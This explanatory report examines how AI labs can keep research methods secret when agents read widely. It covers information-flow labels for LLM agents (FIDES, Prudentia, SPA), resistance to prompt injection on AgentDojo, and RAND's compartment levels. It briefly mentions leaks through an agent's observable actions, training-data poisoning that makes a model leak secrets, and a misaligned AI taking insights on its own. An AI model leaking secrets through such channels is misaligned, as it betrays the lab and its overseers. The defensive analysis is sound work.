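Joins only ever make labels more restrictive, so everything written by an agent that reads widely ends up with the top label. This problem is called label creep. Suppose a company has 50 employees and each file is open to a random 40 of them. After an agent has read ten files, about five people may read what it writes. After 20 files, the expected number is below one. Real access lists overlap much more than random ones, so the number of permitted readers would fall more slowly, but a research agent may read hundreds of files in a day.

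Variables keep untrusted text out of the agent's context only until the agent has to look inside one. Once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that text. Microsoft lists this among FIDES's current limitations.

Much of the restriction is unnecessary. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with NeuroTaint, a tracker that the paper introduces. In 140 test scenarios, an agent read data but none of it reached the output. FIDES flagged 94 of them, and NeuroTaint flagged one. FIDES also missed 23 of 40 scenarios in which the data influenced only what the agent chose to do, and NeuroTaint missed three.

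Costa and colleagues acknowledge the second weakness. FIDES guarantees only that restricted data doesn't flow directly into an unapproved place, so someone who can watch the agent's actions may still learn from them. If an agent posts a public progress note every evening and the check blocks the note on the day of run 31, a reader could guess from the missing note that the agent found something. To close this gap completely, FIDES would have to forbid nearly all public actions after the agent had read anything secret, which the researchers consider too restrictive.

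A company can slow label creep by dividing the work among several agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents on random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, some of which returned sensitive data. The simulation used no language model. In larger teams, fewer calls per task carried the sensitive label, because each agent had its own memory and its labels didn't spread to the others. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped, whatever the team's layout.

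The layout of connections between agents also mattered. When all messages passed through one coordinating agent, that agent picked up every label it relayed. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, this layout labeled about five percentage points more of the calls sensitive than direct connections did. But the number of direct connections grows quickly, from 10 for five agents to 190 for 20, and the company has to monitor each one. Even with the best layout, many calls carried a label they had only inherited, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that design isn't enough without a safe way to lower labels.

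### Letting the agent plan around its labels

FIDES checks the main model's decisions without telling it the rules, so the model can run into blocks it could have avoided. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built Prudentia, an agent on top of FIDES that sees the label on its context and the policy on each tool. Before opening a variable, Prudentia has to explain why it needs the contents and which tools it will call afterward.

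Kolluri and colleagues measured how often a person would have to approve an action. They argue this is the fairer comparison, because companies already have people approve the actions of agents without labels. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed with OpenAI's o3-mini model and no human help.

| Agent | Completed with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
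| Basic with labels, approval only when a check fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 36.8 but completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%). The researchers counted the approvals the agents would have needed and assumed a person would grant them, so the study doesn't show how carefully people would read the requests.

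Prudentia can save some approvals by asking the user once to vouch for an email. Otherwise, an agent that opens an email with a ten-item to-do list as untrusted text may need ten approvals, one for each action. Security researchers call vouching for data in this way endorsement, and they call lowering a confidentiality label declassification. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of agents' conversations, endorsement can loosen the rules about trust without weakening the protection of secrets.

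Prudentia deliberately has no such request for declassification. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether private information may go out depends on the situation, so a person should approve each message separately. This is sensible, but it would save a research lab little reading. The lab's main concern is secrets in outgoing reports, and a person would have to read each report to approve it.

### Checking the whole plan in advance

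*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) makes the agent write its complete plan before any tool runs, in a small language with six kinds of step, including conditions and loops. A program follows the labels through the plan and rejects it if any step would break a rule. Every step inside a condition inherits the label of the data that the condition tests, so the program can catch leaks through the agent's choice of action, which FIDES can miss. SPA also stores results with their labels, so a restricted file that the agent saves on Monday is still restricted on Tuesday.

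Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with gpt-5.4-nano, a small model. With planning in advance alone, four of 949 attempted attacks succeeded. Turning on the label checks reduced that to zero but cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks rejected about half the plans, mostly because untrusted data would have reached a tool that required trusted data. A lab that enforced only the confidentiality labels might lose fewer tasks, though Girrens and Wang didn't test this.

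On tasks split over several requests, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. When a later request depended on an earlier result that SPA had stored, the agent with label checks retrieved that result 89.9% of the time.

Another reason SPA fits research poorly is that the model that writes the plan never sees any results, from the current request or earlier ones. It sees only descriptions, such as "table of training costs". A plan can include forty experiments and a rule for picking the cheapest, but not an idea that occurs to the agent because run 17 crashed or run 31 did surprisingly well.

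### Following information through a model

Label creep would mostly disappear if software could tell which inputs a model had used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organizations, treats identifying those inputs as an open problem. For now, the only safe assumption is that a model's output depends on everything in its context. This leads to what the paper calls label explosion, where every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

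*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes three directions for research but reports no results for any of them. Software could replace fixed labels with estimates of how much each output reveals about each input. It could also remove or change an input and measure how the agent's actions change, to see whether that input mattered. Or researchers could trace the information through the model's internal workings.

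*Sightline* (2026), an early test of such methods, estimates which inputs really flow into each tool call and drops the labels of the others. On an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. At that rate, if the hypothetical company's nine agents each completed one episode a day, a label that should have stayed would disappear about once every three days. Estimating labels therefore brings back the kind of error that classifiers make, although a lab could use the estimates to decide which files a person should review first.

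Other designs avoid the problem by labeling only what crosses the agent's boundary. The checker in *Kairos* (2026) can't observe the model or the agent's private memory, so it has to re-establish labels on whatever leaves the agent. This requires no changes to the agent, but it doesn't show what the model did with its inputs.

### Setting the first labels and lowering them later

Every guarantee in these systems depends on the labels that data has when it enters. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every kind of field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. This let them test the checks separately from labeling errors, but it also meant that no attack could arrive in a field wrongly marked as trusted. That could happen at a company, which doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

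The easiest way to start labeling for confidentiality is to use the access lists a company already has. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its readers, while noting that people may have shared it more widely. Microsoft worked with GitHub to label files from private repositories as private and those from public repositories as public. Labels based on existing access lists repeat any mistakes in them, so a group that shouldn't have access to a folder could also open the agent's report on it.

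Unlabeled sources are a greater danger. Microsoft's toolkit treats a tool as trusted and public if its developer forgets to label it. *Kairos* treats content outside its policy as untrusted and public. Both defaults would let an agent publish the contents of an unlabeled folder of experiment notes. Microsoft is considering a stricter default that would mark unlabeled data as untrusted, but this wouldn't make the data private. A lab should probably treat unlabeled data as open only to the project's members. Refusing all unlabeled tools would stop work. *APPA* (2026) partly addresses this problem by letting a company label its tools gradually, while still combining reader sets by intersection.

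Correct starting labels wouldn't solve the compilation problem, which also affects Copilot's documents. A report made from unrestricted files would be labeled unrestricted, even if it were the only document that explained run 31. Here too, the company could restrict the whole project from the start.

Someone has to be able to lower the label. Suppose the manager wants to tell the sales department that support answers will soon cost less to produce. That information comes from a restricted report, so its label blocks the message, even though it reveals nothing about the method. The software can't lower the label itself without judging the content.

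Security researchers classify such releases by what goes out, who may approve it, where and when. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a narrow version in which each approval lets one agent send one exact text, made from particular versions of the sources, to one destination, once. The system can't control what the recipient does with the text after it arrives.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a verified signature could support such decisions, for example by showing that a code change came from a known maintainer. It adds that a signature proves only where something came from, so signed content shouldn't be trusted automatically.

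The approval request should also state the risk. In Microsoft's sample rule for Teams, the request lists the people who would gain access to information they couldn't read before. In another of the post's examples, Marco isn't entitled to see the quarterly sales figures. An agent that has read both his email and a colleague's email containing the figures needs a person's approval to reply to him.

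A list of names is enough to decide about Marco, because everyone involved knows the figures are confidential. For the hypothetical company's report, the person approving the release must also notice that one sentence explains run 31, so the request has to go to someone who would recognize a valuable training method.

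## RAND's proposal for protecting an AI lab's research methods

The main idea of RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, is that approving a release is easier if few people and programs hold the whole secret. They recommend dividing a lab's research into compartments, each a defined set of information open only to the people or systems on its access list. A thief who breaks into one compartment, or bribes someone who works in it, then gets only part of what the lab knows.

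### What makes an insight hard to guard

The report covers insights that improve how a lab trains a model (such as a better way to filter data), improve a model after its main training with little extra compute, or make a finished model run faster. It excludes raw datasets and public knowledge, but a company's private implementation of a public idea can count.

Four properties determine how hard an insight is to protect, and most of them make the rule behind the hypothetical company's run 31 difficult to protect.

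- **Size.** The rule fits in 14 words, so one person can memorize it. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code has to be copied.
- **Access.** The rule is useless unless the engineers who prepare the training data know it.
- **Medium.** It exists in several files and in the head of anyone who has read the report.
- **Observability.** Outsiders can sometimes infer a method from a product. This rule is nearly invisible from outside, since customers see only a chatbot.

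A thief would also want the insight more if it transfers well to other models or stays valuable for longer before rivals find it or something better.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, was simple enough that an overheard phone call could have leaked it. They describe five levels of security for the whole organization rather than separate protections for each kind of insight, because the same recipe usually exists in code, in documents and in people's memories.

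### Twenty experts and 44 ways to steal a method

The levels rest mainly on the judgment of 20 experts. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. They rated which attacks were feasible for which attackers and how well various measures would work. The RAND team compared the two sets of ratings to find measures that were too weak or too strong, and adjusted the levels.

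The resulting list has 44 attack vectors, or ways to obtain an insight without authorization. Of these, 38 come from RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. The six new ones are watching or listening from outside a building, planting devices inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing researchers out in friendly conversation, exploiting what former employees know, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. The experts worried most about human sources, such as employees who say too much at a conference.

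Only one participant is listed under AI research and one under AI safety. Most of the others worked in security or intelligence, so the panel was well suited to judging how spies work but had little expertise in how much a measure would disrupt research. The appendix that the report cites for the full ratings is about compartments, so outsiders can't check how strongly the experts backed a particular measure. Nobody tested the levels against real or simulated thefts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the levels a rough tool and warn against using them as a compliance checklist.

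Each level is meant to stop a particular class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Main measures for labels, compartments and data loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | General security, no compartments |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it |
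| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal labels, file tags, DLP, code-named compartments, monitoring of flows between them |
| 4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Tracking of derived files, marked copies, separate encryption keys, no outside AI coding assistants |
| 5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's help | Staff confined to one compartment, transfers by hand, no remote work |

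### Labels and data-loss prevention at levels 3 and 4

At level 3, the lab gives insights and related documents formal labels, such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", based on how much damage disclosure would cause. It stores the files on systems that can tag each one with its label, compartment and handling rules. The operating system then enforces the tag, for example by refusing to copy the file to an unapproved folder or by letting only certain programs open it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest SELinux, a Linux security feature, as one way to do this. These tags work on any type of file, so all 136 of the hypothetical agent's files could have one, whereas at most two could in SharePoint.

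Level 3 also calls for data-loss prevention software. The report doesn't specify how the software should recognize an insight, so the limits of commercial matching methods apply here too. A separate monitor logs whatever people or programs read, write or export across compartments and raises an alert for risky patterns, such as repeated copying from several compartments into one place.

The report illustrates this with an imaginary lab. One compartment, code-named ALPINE, holds a recipe for training models with much less computing power. Dr. Chen works in another, SUMMIT, and needs to know how the recipe's savings depend on the training data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 3, a researcher in ALPINE writes Dr. Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a logged channel. At level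 4, two people in ALPINE must approve the transfer, and her copy of the summary carries a unique mark. At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE, and staff carry the summary between buildings on removable media.

The summary is the weak point. If the recipe were the rule from run 31, a truthful answer to Dr. Chen would be that the savings are largest when customers often repeat their questions, which gives away most of the method. Summaries can protect a recipe with many parts much better than they can protect a single idea.

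At Level 4, the kernel, the core of the operating system, also tags the copies, exports and intermediate files that result when a program opens a sensitive file. Nobody can then write them to a USB drive or an unapproved network folder without a logged exemption. If Dr. Chen uses the ALPINE summary in her own document, that document inherits the restrictions.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't explain how the kernel would decide which files are derived from a sensitive one. The simplest method is to tag everything a program writes after it opens a sensitive file. This would catch a paraphrase, which fingerprinting can't, but it would also tag a lot of harmless material.

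### One recipe in three files

Suppose the hypothetical company reaches level 4 and tags its existing training code. The agent reads that code, runs its forty experiments and discovers the rule, which ends up in a script, a report and the agent log.

| Measure | Script | Report | Agent log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label chosen by a person | Only after someone has read the script | Likely, since the manager reads the report | Unlikely, since nobody reads the log |
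| DLP on outgoing data | Misses the new rule | Misses the new rule unless someone has added its wording | Can match the old training code it quotes, but not the new rule |
| Tracking of derived files | Tagged | Tagged | Tagged, except for any copy at the model's provider |
| Marked copies | Possible when the company hands out copies | Possible when the company hands out copies | Contains the marks of any files the agent read |

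Tracking does best because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the discovery. The agent opened tagged training code before it wrote anything, so every file it wrote would be tagged, including the script with the four important lines. However, the 39 less successful runs get the same tag, so the tag doesn't help a reviewer find the discovery. An agent that started from public code and found the same rule would produce untagged files. To catch those, the company would have to tag the whole project folder in advance.

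The tag also has to follow the agent between servers if its experiments run on several machines. Posts on the agents' shared forum probably sit in one database, where a file tag can't separate a sensitive post from a harmless one, so the whole forum would need to be inside the compartment.

Marked copies help a lab trace a leak after it happens. The lab gives each person or team a slightly different version of a document. Five details with two harmless variants each produce 32 distinct versions. If one version turns up at a competitor, the lab knows whose copy it was.

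Agents make it harder to trace leaks by giving each reader a differently marked copy. When an agent summarizes a document in its own words, differences in phrasing disappear. Differences in numbers are more likely to survive, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest using slightly altered recipes and parameter settings as traps. But an agent that reads an altered recipe will run it, so the lab's own experiments could go wrong. And if an agent posts the contents of its marked copy on a forum, the mark identifies the agent's copy, not the person who leaked the post.

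### An agent with access to two compartments

The hypothetical agent needed both the training code and customer support chats. A careful company would keep these in separate compartments, because the engineers who train the model have little reason to read customers' phone numbers.

At level 3, the company would have to give the agent access to both compartments. The agent would then spend the day copying from them into one folder, which is the pattern the monitor is supposed to catch. If each experiment set off an alert, one agent would cause 40 alerts a day. The company could approve the pattern in advance, but then the monitor would also ignore the same copying by an attacker who had taken over the agent.

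At level 4, each output derives from both compartments, and the proposal has no rule for combining their tags. The FIDES rule would limit the report on run 31 to people admitted to both compartments, and a small company might have only one such person. It is also unclear which compartment's key should encrypt the report.

At level 5, people who work in the most sensitive compartments can't belong to two at once. If the same restriction applied to agents, one agent would see the training code and another the chats, and perhaps neither would discover the rule. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for human researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

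The agents could exchange summaries, as ALPINE and SUMMIT do. But if nine agents each needed five summaries a day from other compartments, and a person took 20 minutes to write each one, the writing would take 15 hours a day. A more practical choice would be to create a new compartment for the project, holding only the code and chats the agent needs. Each new compartment of this kind would be another place where a thief could find both code and chats.

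### Who decides, and who counts as a user

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each lab choose which insights to protect. They argue that the choice depends on matters outside their report, such as whether an insight could help someone do harm and how soon others would find it anyway. This is fair for a framework meant to suit many companies, but it means two labs at level 3 could protect very different files.

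The report also doesn't discuss software that judges how sensitive a file is and labels it. Its only automatic labeling copies existing tags to derived files. Someone still has to label the first files, and the report doesn't estimate how long this would take or how often people would get it wrong. Labeling by hand would be a heavy workload at a lab full of agents, though caution about classifiers would be understandable, given how little anyone has tested them on research files.

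The report discusses AI mostly as a way for secrets to leak. A coding assistant with access to a whole codebase can suggest restricted code to an engineer who isn't allowed to open it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a 2025 flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract source code and access keys from private repositories. They warn that systems that automate research could expose secrets in the same way. The team's scheme for analyzing the expert discussions had categories for attacks that use agents and for a misaligned AI that takes insights on its own, but neither is among the 44 attack vectors.

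RAND's report doesn't treat an agent as a user with its own clearance, but a lab could adapt some of the measures to agents. Compartment access lists can include roles as well as named people, and the monitoring for unusual behavior at level 3 covers service accounts, the accounts under which programs run. Travel rules and mandatory vacations don't apply to agents. Restrictions on changing compartments are easier to impose on agents than on people. Someone who changes compartments at level 5 may need a cooling-off period and still remembers the old work, whereas an agent can start in the new compartment with an empty context.

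That advantage disappears if the lab trains its next model on the agents' logs, because the model could then carry a method into every compartment where it works. A level 2 measure addresses this by requiring the lab to review the risk before it trains on sensitive insights, and to deploy the resulting model only within the same security boundary. A lab that relies on agents should probably treat this as one of its most important rules.

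The level 4 ban on outside AI coding assistants covers those that send data to another vendor, so a lab could still use assistants that run on its own models. The hypothetical company's agent would have to stop work if it ran on another company's model, unless the company switched to a model it could run itself.

### Labels in use at METR and at AI companies

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has published an account of how it handles confidential information, current as of February 17, 2026. Developers give it access to unreleased models, so most of the information it keeps confidential belongs to others. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within the organization, and puts the level at the front of document and chat-channel names. Staff can't share a document externally unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

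METR gives each unreleased model an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or read its output. METR creates a secret copy of its agent and analysis code for each evaluation, and its software limits who can open the transcripts. This is close to a compartment for agent logs, and nobody has to judge each log because access depends on which model produced it.

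METR also records slips and near misses and reviews them. Its policy covers leaks that no file scanner would find. For example, a calendar entry can appear on the display outside a meeting room, and telling someone that METR doesn't have access to one model can reveal something about the others. New staff practice answering awkward questions in mock conversations. These measures depend on people choosing labels and remembering rules. METR doesn't publish the number of slips, so outsiders can't tell how well the measures work.

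Less is public about how AI companies label research. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), citing the Financial Times, describes "tenting" at OpenAI, which restricts each project's code, data and conversations to people admitted to that project. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, staff working on the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who had access. Neither article explains how OpenAI labels individual files.

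The companies' own documents tend to emphasize protecting models. In describing security for its partnerships with countries, OpenAI puts the protection of models first and plans further investment against insider threats. The section headings of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover safety recommendations, risk reports and governance, but not the labeling of research files. Anthropic's first risk report under version 3 of that policy has a section on the security of model weights. This emphasis makes sense in documents about catastrophic risk, because a thief can use stolen weights immediately but needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to exploit a stolen method.

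### What compartments cost

Critics of strict compartmentalization argue that research depends on teams sharing ideas. SiliconANGLE reports that one person told the Financial Times that at OpenAI "you either had everything or nothing", although the company later got better at giving people access to only the projects they needed. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

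Secrecy does further harm when the research is about safety. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that keeping such work inside a company probably makes other safety teams and outside researchers repeat it. Rival labs may also build more capable models without the safety techniques the first lab withheld. A label based only on competitive value would not reflect these harms, so a lab would also need to consider whether sharing each method would make others safer.

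RAND's experts also disagreed about whether strong security was worth the cost. Most on both sides accepted that security was needed and that strong security would be expensive.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A method that halves the computing power a lab needs for training is therefore worth about eight months of average progress. If compartments slowed the lab's research by 10%, it would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. By this rough calculation, compartments would be worthwhile if they lowered the yearly chance of a rival stealing such a method by at least 15 percentage points. The threshold would be lower for a lab with several methods of that value, and higher if the rival lacked the computing power to use what it stole.

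Nobody has measured how much compartments reduce that chance, and talk between researchers may be hard to stop. *How useful is the information you get*, an essay about what people learn from working at an AI company, notes that some companies are good at tracking rumors about their competitors. It also describes often hearing "great gossip" about one company from friends at another. Gossip usually reveals much less than a training method, but the rule from run 31 is only 14 words long, short enough to repeat in conversation. Compartments can't prevent such conversations, but they reduce the number of people who know the rule.
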